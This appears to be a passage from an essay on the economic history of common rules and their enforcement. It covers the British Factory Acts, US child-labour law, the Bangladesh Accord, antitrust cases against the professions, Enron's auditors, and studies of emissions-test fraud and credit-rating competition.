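The Cathys could close their restaurants on Sundays without asking anyone, but John Fielden, who ran a large cotton firm with his partners, believed he had no such freedom over working hours. In 1836 he wrote in *Hours of Labour* that mill owners who wanted a shorter day had to follow the prevailing practice more or less closely "or abandon the trade altogether". His own mills had never run more than 71 hours a week, and he shortened that only when the law also restricted his competitors, to 69 hours after an Act of 1831 and to 67½ for adults after another in 1833.

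Longer hours lowered a mill owner's hourly costs because he paid for his building and machines whether or not they were running. If they cost him £72 a week, he paid £1 per hour of production in a 72-hour week and £1.20 in a 60-hour week. A rival who kept to the longer week could sell the same yarn for less.

This assumes that workers produce as much in their twelfth hour as in their first. The owner quoted in The Peel Web's *A Wise Factory Owner* cut his mill's day from 12 hours to 11 and planned to cut it to 10½. He was satisfied that he could make as much yarn and cloth as cheaply as before, because his workers had more energy. Few other owners copied him, but if his mill was typical, cutting the first hour or so from the day would have cost them very little, and many were resisting a cheap norm.

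Agreements between owners did not look promising either. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked the government for a law on children's work. They wrote that they could not prevent the evils they deplored "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx's *Capital*, which quotes their petition, also describes an agreement that did take effect among mill owners in Blackburn, who shortened their hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove their own yarn, used the cut in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered to help fund the campaign.

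### The Factory Acts and the first inspectors

Parliament's first Factory Act, in 1802, covered pauper apprentices, whom parishes sent to work in mills for food and lodging but no wages. An Act of 1819 barred cotton mills from employing children under nine and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Neither Act provided for paid inspectors, and mill owners could largely ignore both.

The Act of 1833 covered most textile mills and limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week and those under 18 to 12 hours a day. It also required two hours' schooling a day for the younger group. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, four inspectors had to enforce the Act in about 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded it. Harbor writes in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* that some manufacturers had themselves suggested inspectors. An owner who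 meant to obey the law had good reason to want the others inspected.

The inspectors' first difficulty was that nobody could prove a child's age. A surgeon only had to certify that the child looked nine, and some surgeons were careless or dishonest. The Manchester inspector, Rickards, began to accept certificates only from surgeons he had chosen, and his colleagues copied him. A harder problem was that the Act let children work their hours at any time between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Owners worked them in relays, so an inspector who found a child at a machine could not tell how long that child had already worked.

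The inspectors had to report to the government at least twice a year, and this may have mattered more than the prosecutions they brought. Their reports explained how owners got round the law, and owners who had obeyed it petitioned Parliament about competitors who had not. Parliament closed several loopholes with a new Act in 1844. Working hours were now counted from when the first child started work in the morning, as shown by a public clock, and a child who worked before noon could not work after one o'clock. The Act also limited women to 12 hours a day.

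Fielden steered the Ten Hours Act through Parliament in 1847. A trade depression helped him, because many mills were already running short hours and had less to lose. The Act limited women and those aged 13 to 18 to ten hours a day from May 1848. Campaigners expected men's hours to fall too, since a mill could hardly run without the women and teenagers. Instead, owners went back to relays. Men who worked overtime told the inspector Leonard Horner that they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would take their jobs if they refused the extra hours.

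Local magistrates often sided with the owners. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts and won support in only one. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a relay scheme that the inspector rejected. Eskrigge then sat as a magistrate in the trial of another spinner who had used the same scheme. He helped acquit the man and introduced the scheme in his own mill. As Marx notes, the 1831 Act had already barred mill owners from judging such cases. Penalties were also small. A court record in The National Archives shows that one charge against a Burnley employer was dropped on payment of costs, "in consideration of the state of trade".

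A compromise in 1850 ended the relays. Women and young people could now work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with at least an hour and a half for meals, which limited their working day to 10½ hours. Reliable enforcement therefore came 17 years after the Act that created the inspectors, and only after Parliament had passed three more Acts. Owners had predicted ruin throughout, but Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, judges that the inspectors made the experiment a success without ruining the British economy.

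### Which mill owners gained from the law

A common rule can cost some firms more than others. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that large textile manufacturers backed the 1833 Act because it hurt their smaller competitors more. Most big mills ran on steam, but many smaller ones ran on water and needed long days to catch up after the river flooded or ran dry. Water-powered mills also relied more on children, who made up about 21 percent of their workers in 1835, compared with 14 percent in steam-powered mills, according to estimates in a footnote to Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). If the Act forced the water mills to produce less, cloth prices would rise and the steam mills would profit.

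Marvel found that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately. But as Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) points out, he could not tell whether this was because big mills had more influence or because small ones broke the law more often. Many manufacturers also fought the Act, so hard that in 1835 the government proposed applying the children's limits up to age 12 instead of 13.

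Other groups had something to gain too. A public meeting in Leeds in 1831 resolved that limiting hours would create jobs for men. Doepke and Zilibotti's *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* formally models this motive, with unskilled adults supporting a ban because children compete with them and push down their wages. Özgür's *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (2012) contrasts that view with that of Karl Polanyi, who credited landowners resisting the mill owners' growing power.

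These explanations are compatible, since a bill can pass with votes from people who want different things. If Marvel is even partly right, one reason the Act lasted is that it gave some powerful firms an advantage over others. Support from such firms makes a common rule easier to pass, but they may lobby for the version that hurts their competitors most.

### Whether the law reduced child labour

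Nardinelli argued that the long decline of child labour began before 1833 and that the Factory Acts merely hastened it. He attributed the decline mainly to better machines, which reduced the demand for children, and to rising incomes, which let parents keep them at home. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, also finds that the share of children fell before effective legislation. Early mills hired children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, and that changed once the first generation of mill workers had grown up.

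The inspectors' figures show that the share of textile workers who were under 13 fell from 15.9 percent in 1835 to 7.9 percent in 1838, with a sudden drop just after enforcement began. You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, doubt that the fall was real. They traced children from the records of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills, to the 1851 census, and found that the census had missed the jobs of about a third of them. When they corrected for this in cotton alone, they got about 58,000 textile workers aged 8 to 12 in 1851, compared with the 56,000 under 13 whom the inspectors had counted in 1835. The comparison is rough, because the census probably included some children who worked at home. But the Strutts' records show no early decline either. Children made up 17.9 percent of their workforce in 1838 and 22 percent in 1841, and their numbers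 fell most after 1860.

These firms were technologically advanced, which fits poorly with Nardinelli's argument that machines displaced children. Marvel's argument also fits poorly, because Quarry Bank began as a water mill and was part of one of the largest cotton businesses in Britain. Big firms could more easily afford the schools and shift systems that the law required for children, according to You and Tertzakian, so size may have mattered more than the source of power.

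One part of the law was meant to shorten children's working day, so the number of children in the mills doesn't show whether that part worked. In 1851, 36 of the 406 workers at Quarry Bank were children on half time. They earned 1s 3d a week, and the mill kept records of their attendance at school. The Acts limited their hours, while children elsewhere in the economy had no such limit. Child labour took several more decades to end altogether, and growing wealth probably did more than the law to end it, as Shleifer's model would predict.

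### Cotton mills and the American states

Britain's Parliament made rules for all the country's mills, while each American state made its own and competed with the others for investment. In the 1890s Alabama repealed a law limiting children's hours at the request of a Massachusetts company that planned to build a mill there. Defenders of child labour also made a moral argument for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts that in 1791 Alexander Hamilton recommended factory work for children who "would otherwise be idle". Opponents of a child-labour bill in Georgia made much the same argument in 1900, and the bill failed.

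Congress tried to stop the undercutting in 1916 with the Keating-Owen Act. The Act banned interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children under 14, or that worked 14- and 15-year-olds for more than eight hours a day. Southern mill owners organised a test case in the name of Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court struck down the Act by five votes to four. Justice William Day accepted that a state with strict rules might suffer from competition with a lax one, but held that the Constitution gave Congress no power to correct this. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that once goods crossed a state line, Congress could regulate them as it saw fit.

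Congress then put a 10 percent tax on the profits of firms that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. A constitutional amendment passed Congress in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Meanwhile, the cotton industry kept moving south, mainly for cheaper labour.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage, required extra pay for long hours, and barred most factory work for children under 16. Fred Darby, who owned a lumber company in Georgia, challenged it, but in *United States v. Darby* (1941) the Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. Congress could now stop firms from using low standards in one state to win customers in another.

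By then, child labour was already rare in most industries. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with a job fell from about 18 percent in 1910 to about 5 percent in 1930, while courts were striking down the national laws. State laws may not explain the fall either. Carolyn Moehling (1999) compared 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds in states that did and did not set a minimum working age of 14, and found that these laws had little effect between 1880 and 1910. The 1938 Act therefore probably did more to change wages and hours, which were still costly to improve, than to remove children from factories.

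### Company codes in global supply chains

The 1938 Act applied to every American mill, but not to mills abroad. When clothing and shoe companies moved production to Asia and Latin America, no single government could set rules for all their suppliers, and governments that wanted the jobs had reason to enforce their own laws lightly. From the 1990s, many brands responded by asking suppliers to follow codes of conduct and paying auditors to check that they did.

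The political scientist Richard Locke obtained Nike's audits of more than 800 factories in 51 countries. Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause (2007) found that conditions at almost 80 percent of Nike's suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. Brands were partly responsible, because they demanded low prices and changed orders at short notice, and factories met the deadlines through overtime that the brands' own codes prohibited. A factory that sold to several brands also had little reason to spend heavily to satisfy one of them. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke concluded that private codes worked best where governments also enforced labour law.

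Auditors could miss lethal dangers. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory received a certificate for good working conditions.

Publicity worked better than codes alone. In Indonesia in the 1990s, activists targeted the suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) compared wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts with wages elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. The campaigns led to large real wage increases. Profits and investment fell and small plants were more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment. The brands had reputations to protect and enough profit to pay for better conditions, so this result may not apply to factories that make unbranded goods.

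A company can avoid a scandal without helping the people affected. After reports that children were stitching footballs in Pakistan, several brands moved the work into monitored centres. The Boston Fed's *Eliminating Child Labor* notes that women who had stitched at home lost income as a result. One company, Baden Sports, moved production to China, which kept child labour out of its supply chain but did not help its former workers.

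Cambodia's factory programme combined publicity with a reward. Under a trade agreement signed in 1999, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing if factory conditions improved. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, inspected the factories and published reports naming the factories that broke the law. It stopped naming them in 2006 and started again in 2014. Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown and colleagues (2012) found that improvement slowed after the naming stopped, though factories mostly kept the improvements they had already made. Raymond Robertson (2020) found that compliance rose once the naming resumed. Inspections had continued during the pause, so the difference came from letting buyers and the public see the results.

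### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Managers had ordered the workers inside although cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe.

Within weeks, trade unions and mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the legal liability and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

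| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, plus global and Bangladeshi unions | 29 companies |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| If a brand broke its promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | Other members could expel it |
| Repairs reported complete by late 2018 | About 90% of hazards found at first inspection | 93% |

Both groups hired engineers, published inspection results, and told members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. An owner who refused therefore risked losing dozens of customers at once. Individual brands' codes had never created that risk, because a supplier could drop one strict brand and keep the others.

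The repair figures don't show that the binding agreement did better. But each group reported its own progress, they counted different sets of repairs, and the Alliance had fewer factories to fix. Working alongside a stricter rival may also have pushed Alliance members to do more than they would have done alone. The roughly 1,500 factories that supplied neither group are a better comparison. The government was responsible for those, and repairs there went much more slowly.

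The Accord's legal force mattered when brands fell behind. In 2016 unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to help pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. No union could have brought such a case against a member of the Alliance.

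Laura Boudreau (2024) still found some benefit from the Alliance in an experiment with 84 of its factories. The Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers, starting in some factories before the rest. Enforcement raised compliance and improved measured safety, with no significant harm to the businesses. Factories that were already well managed accounted for most of the improvement, so enforcement may do less at the worst-managed ones.

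Bangladesh's clothing exports kept growing as its factories became safer, from about $21 billion a year in 2013 to $34 billion in 2019. Low wages still made it a cheap place to buy from, and factory owners bore much of the cost of the safety improvements. Mark Anner (2018) calculated that the prices brands paid them fell by 13 percent in the five years after the Rana Plaza disaster. The brands had agreed not to compete on building safety, but they still competed on price. The Accord's inspections also did not yet cover boilers in 2017, when a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory its engineers had inspected.

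The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and some of its members set up a voluntary successor called Nirapon. The Accord lasted longer but lost control of its inspections in Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government wanted foreign inspectors to leave, and after a long court dispute a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners have equal numbers of seats on its board. Like the weavers of Wildberg, the owners now help supervise inspections of their own workplaces, although the brands and unions together can outvote them.

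The brands' legal commitments continue under the International Accord, which replaced the original agreement in 2021 and expanded to Pakistan in 2023. Its current version took effect in November 2023 for three years, with automatic renewal for three more. Signing is still voluntary, and brands that decline can buy from the same factories without paying for the inspections.

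## Historical cases: professional ethics and the courts

A lawyer who loses a licence has to stop practising law, whereas a clothing brand can leave the International Accord and keep selling clothes. Professions such as law, medicine and engineering combine a licence with a code of conduct, long training that instils the code, and discipline by fellow members. Clients need this protection because they often can't judge the work, even after paying for it. But members who write their own code can also use it to stop one another from competing, as the craft guilds did.

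American lawyers once advertised freely, and *Attorney Advertising and Competition at the Bar* (Calvani, Langenfeld and Shuford, 1988) describes how that ended. The first state code of ethics, which Alabama's bar adopted in 1887, still allowed newspaper advertisements. In 1908 the American Bar Association declared it unprofessional to seek business by advertising, and every state eventually adopted its rules. The engineers' code banned price bidding, and the doctors' code discouraged doctors from working for businesses owned by non-doctors. Most observers assumed that antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, did not apply to these "learned professions".

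### Lawyers' fees and advertisements

In 1971 a couple named Goldfarb needed a lawyer to check the title to a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. The first one they asked charged 1 percent of the property's value, the minimum on the county bar association's fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others. Nineteen replied, and none offered to charge less. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the schedule was illegal price fixing.

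Lawyers had kept to the minimum fee schedule even though nobody had been formally punished for departing from it. Every Virginia lawyer had to belong to the state bar, which had warned that habitually charging less raised a presumption of misconduct. Lawyers could also count on one another not to undercut. The county association presented its fees as a matter of dignity and integrity, but a 1962 state bar report on fees had opened with the complaint that lawyers were committing "economic suicide".

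Two Phoenix lawyers, John Bates and Van O'Steen, ended the advertising ban. They ran a clinic for routine cases and kept prices low by using standard forms and taking many clients. To find enough clients, they advertised in 1976, offering an uncontested divorce for $175 plus a court fee, when the state bar's own low-cost programme charged $250. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected their antitrust argument, because Arizona's highest court had imposed the ban and antitrust law does not apply to a state's own commands. The justices struck down the ban on free-speech grounds instead, by five votes to four. The majority thought the ban had begun as a rule of etiquette rather than ethics, and left states free to punish misleading advertisements.

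### The engineers' ban on price bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, of whom 12,000 were consultants. From 1964 its code barred members from giving a client any figure that would allow a price comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. The client was supposed to choose by reputation, then negotiate a fee, and move on to another engineer if the talks failed. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

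The society argued that bidding would make buildings worse. Designing an efficient structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, and it is cheaper for the engineer to specify a wasteful one. An engineer who won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on this work, and a client who always took the lowest bid might end up with an unsafe building. Engineers' fees were only about 5 percent of construction costs, but their decisions determined at least half of those costs. On a $10 million building, a bid that cut the fee by a fifth would save the client $100,000, while a careless design that added 2 percent to construction costs would cost the client $200,000.

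In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to weigh the argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. The trial court had made no finding on whether it did, and the justices saw no need for one. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the society's ban on bidding could protect quality only by keeping prices up, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Judges could ask whether an agreement promoted or suppressed competition, but could not consider the benefits of suppressing it. He added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing antitrust law. He was willing to assume that "competition is not entirely conducive to ethical behavior", but left any exceptions to Congress.

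The ban was also much broader than the safety argument required. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that it applied even when the client had given every engineer complete information about the project. The society had also let members bid for work abroad until 1968 wherever local law or practice required it, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that bidding endangers lives.

The society deleted the ban from its code, according to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025). Clients could still choose an engineer without asking for prices, and the Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to do so. This practice therefore survived where buyers adopted it, but engineers could no longer agree to impose it on everyone.

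### The doctors' code

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, filed a broader complaint against the American Medical Association in 1975. The FTC found that the association's ethics rules stopped doctors from publicising their prices and held back group health plans, which hire doctors on contract and limit patients' choice of doctor. In 1979 it ordered the association to stop using ethics rules against advertising, these contracts and non-doctors who owned or managed medical businesses. The association could still punish deceptive advertising.

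In *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order with small changes. One judge dissented, arguing that the association had hardly enforced the old rules and had already rewritten them. The association's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had accepted truthful advertising of fees 14 months before the *Bates* decision. By the time of the Supreme Court case, the association no longer claimed that its earlier conduct had been lawful (FTC, 2015). The Court split 4–4 in 1982, which left the order in force.

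Professional groups also asked Congress, unsuccessfully, to exempt them from the FTC's oversight. The Heritage Foundation's *Antitrust and Professionals* warned that such an exemption would encourage other trades to seek licences. By one estimate, about 800 occupations already required a licence in at least one state.

### Prices and quality after the bans

Advertising seems to have made routine legal work cheaper. In *Attorney Advertising and the Contingency Fee Cost Paradox*, Engstrom accepts that prices for this work fell in the years just after *Bates*, but doubts that the same happened in injury cases, where lawyers usually take a share of the compensation. In a Stanford Law School article, she cites a study in which injury lawyers who advertised charged 3 percent more than those who did not, in the cities with statistically significant results. Injury lawyers' spending on advertising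 rose sharply, yet their share of the compensation stayed at about 33 percent. They advertised quality, which clients could not compare the way they could compare the prices that legal clinics had advertised.

There is less evidence on the quality of legal work. In *Advertising and the Price and Quality of Legal Services*, Muris and McChesney (1979) compared the divorce work of one advertising clinic, Jacoby & Meyers, with that of traditional firms in Los Angeles. They found no loss of quality, but a single clinic may not be typical. *Lying Lawyers and Recumbent Regulators* (2015) found gaps between what lawyers promised in advertisements and how they performed, but it covered only thirty cases per lawyer, and nobody had asked the lawyers to explain the gaps.

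FTC economists ran a better test on optometrists in 1980, sending trained people with known prescriptions to have their eyes examined. Advertising bans raised prices, but examinations were about as thorough on average in cities that allowed advertising. Optometrists who advertised gave less thorough examinations than local rivals who did not. But cities that restricted advertising had about as many of these hasty examinations, and patients there paid more for them.

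### The rules that stayed

Courts left most rules about the treatment of clients in place, and some of these are costly. A law firm must turn away a new client whose interests conflict with those of an existing one, even though a rival will take the work. This rule has lasted for more than a century, partly because people outside the firm have reasons to enforce it. An opponent or former client can ask a judge to remove the firm from a case, and a client harmed by the conflict can sue. Large firms lose less business to the rule by asking clients to waive some conflicts in advance.

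Doctors' codes had no such outside enforcers. The medical association's 1957 code told doctors not to pay or accept commissions for referring patients, but patients could rarely find out about these commissions. Congress outlawed such payments for patients in federal health programmes in 1972. Doctors could still profit from referrals by owning the laboratory or clinic that received the patient. Jean Mitchell and Elton Scott (1992) found that at least 40 percent of practising doctors in Florida had invested in a business to which they could refer patients. Congress began to restrict referrals of this kind in 1989.

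The engineers' code still requires members to put public safety first. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) describes advisory opinions from the society's ethics board. In one, the board told an engineer not to remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, even on a supervisor's orders. Apart from the bidding case, O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to engineers' ethics rules.

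Courts have also accepted some rules that compensate for buyers' ignorance. O'Keefe contrasts two Supreme Court cases about dentists. In 1986 the Court struck down an agreement among dentists to withhold X-rays from insurers, which they had defended as protecting patients. In 1999 it was more lenient towards limits on advertising discounts, because patients have trouble checking claims about discounts.

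It is harder to tell how well engineers follow their safety rules. Discipline can be severe. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, but only after walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people. Many engineers have no licence to lose. In the late 1970s, fewer than half of America's 750,000 graduate engineers were registered, and many states let manufacturers employ unregistered ones.

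On the whole, rules that protected clients outlasted rules that protected professionals' incomes. But this partly reflects which rules judges chose to strike down, so it doesn't show that the client rules could have survived competition on their own. Where clients couldn't detect a breach, as with doctors' commissions, the profession's own rule was weak until Congress backed it with a law.

### Auditors and Enron

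Defenders of the old restrictions feared that commercial habits would weaken professional ethics in general. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in a dissent that lawyers should keep to "standards beyond those prevailing in the marketplace" (reported in Reason's *Further & More*, 1985). Auditing is the best evidence for this fear. Since the 1930s, federal law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant check their accounts. The company pays for the audit but investors rely on it, so an auditor can please the company by failing the investors the audit is meant to protect. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem.

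The accountants' institute dropped its ban on competitive bidding in 1972, in a settlement with the Justice Department, and by the end of the decade it had also dropped its bans on advertising and uninvited solicitation. Michael Maher and colleagues (1992) found that inflation-adjusted audit fees fell between 1977 and 1981. Meanwhile the large firms expanded into consulting, which they could sell to the companies they audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that consulting and similar services grew from 13 percent of the largest firms' revenue in 1981 to half in 1999.

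In 2000 the commission's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed barring auditors from selling many of these services to audit clients. The firms lobbied hard, and the commission settled for a weaker rule that relied heavily on disclosure. Enron, an energy company, then disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for that year's audit and $27 million for other work.

In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive and that the fees it paid Andersen might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. In March, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

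Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients had been leaving for months, and in August it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of a firm that had employed 85,000 people. Loss of reputation punished Andersen severely, but too late to protect Enron's investors. Peer discipline had not worked either. The large firms reviewed one another, and weeks after Enron's bankruptcy Deloitte & Touche published a review that found Andersen's quality controls adequate.

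It is less certain that competition caused the failure. Nearly thirty years passed between the end of the bidding ban and Enron's collapse. John Coffee, a law professor, also blames court rulings and a 1995 law that made it harder for investors to sue auditors. The evidence on whether consulting fees compromised audits is mixed. Richard Frankel and colleagues (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors, but Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) found that auditors who sold more consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Even without consulting work, an auditor may go easy on a client to keep the audit fee.

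The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 held auditors to a stricter common rule on independence. It barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection reported more problems at their clients, which suggests that inspection made them stricter.

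Auditors at KPMG also cheated on inspections. The firm hired people from the board's staff and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.

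### Outside owners

The ban on outside ownership protects clients and professionals' incomes. Doctors who own their practice can accept less profit for a patient's sake without answering to investors. The ban also keeps out competitors with more money to invest.

The FTC's order stopped the medical association from enforcing such a ban, but many states still have laws against companies practising medicine. Investors get round these laws by buying a management company that runs the practice, while a doctor formally owns the practice itself. Yashaswini Singh and colleagues (2022) compared 578 skin, eye and digestive-disease practices that private equity firms had bought with similar independent ones. After the purchase, charges per claim rose by 20 percent and the amounts insurers allowed by 11 percent, relative to the independent practices. The study did not measure whether patients' health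 suffered. Sneha Kannan and colleagues (2023) found that falls, infections and other complications rose by about 25 percent at hospitals bought by private equity firms, relative to other hospitals. But most hospitals had never belonged to their doctors, so this is weaker evidence about the old rule.

Lawyers have kept their ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms in nearly every state because state supreme courts impose it, just as Arizona's supreme court had imposed the ban on lawyer advertising. Jacoby & Meyers challenged New York's ownership ban on constitutional grounds and lost in 2017. The American Antitrust Institute's *Multidisciplinary Partnerships* discusses a related proposal to let lawyers share firms and fees with accountants. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, the American Bar Association rejected that proposal.

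Arizona abolished its ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms in 2021. David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues (2022) found little sign of harm to clients there or in Utah, which was testing similar changes. But the reforms were new, and clients may not recognise poor legal work. In 2025 Arizona licensed KPMG to open a law firm, though federal law still bars it from selling legal services to the public companies it audits.

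## Statistical studies of markets where competition changed

Arthur Andersen failed Enron's investors after auditing had become more commercial, but that history alone can't show whether it would have failed them if the old ban on bidding had stayed in place through the 1980s and 1990s. Economists can better estimate the effect of competition when it increases in some markets but not in similar ones, because the unchanged markets show roughly what would have happened without the increase.

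Suppose garages in each of two towns cheat on 10 of every 100 vehicle inspections. New garages open in the first town, and cheating rises to 16 in 100. In the second town, where no garages open, it rises to 13. Something that affected both towns, such as a stricter test, probably explains 3 of the 6 extra cases in the first town, and competition may explain the other 3. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Gruber and Hungerman used a version of it to study Sunday laws. It gives the wrong answer if cheating in the first town would have risen faster even without the new garages, for instance because new garages tend to open where people drive old cars. It also needs a reliable measure of conduct, which was not available for the German crafts reform of 2004.

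### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state sets the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Passing a car that should fail therefore helps a garage keep the customer and earn more, but it exposes other people to the exhaust.

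Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They could not see which passes were fraudulent, so they looked for garages that passed more cars than the cars' age, mileage, make and model would predict. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this small increase means that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. Over the four years, this added up to about 39,000 extra passes.

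The study compares places with many garages to places with few, and does not follow the same places as competition increases. These places differ in many other ways, so Bennett and his co-authors accept that they have not proved that competition caused the higher pass rates. But some of their results are hard to explain without competition. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City Police Department, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and nearby rivals made no clear difference to their cars' pass rates.

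The best evidence comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, which then has to repeat a series of self-checks while someone drives the car. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass the test with two checks unfinished, but newer cars could have only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. Differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain a gap that begins with the 2001 models.

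New garages responded most to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 at established garages, but new garages with no nearby rivals were stricter than average. New entrants had good reason to be desperate for customers, since 40 percent stopped testing within a year, and they couldn't offer an introductory discount. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this kind of laxity where a regulator fixes the price. Entry control did little to prevent it. Every garage needed a licence, but in 2010 the state revoked only 66 and suspended 109.

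### Bond ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these grades. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made the grades easy to share, the agencies switched to charging the companies they rated. Those companies want high grades, which let them borrow more cheaply.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

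Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to test whether Fitch's growth changed its rivals' ratings. In industries where Fitch gained more, S&P and Moody's became more generous. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale. The figure fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn followed individual companies over time and controlled for their finances.

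The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safer investments, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Defaults were apparently no harder to foresee in the high-share industries, because companies' accounts predicted them just as well. The estimate relies on fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

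Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An honest rating loses an agency some business now and earns it trust later, but that trust is worth less if rivals will take a share of the future profits. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because many bonds come due ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them.

The strongest doubt concerns the comparison between industries. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share, and found no relation between it and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Evidence from ratings of governments is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers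 the years 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another competitor, DBRS, gained share. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

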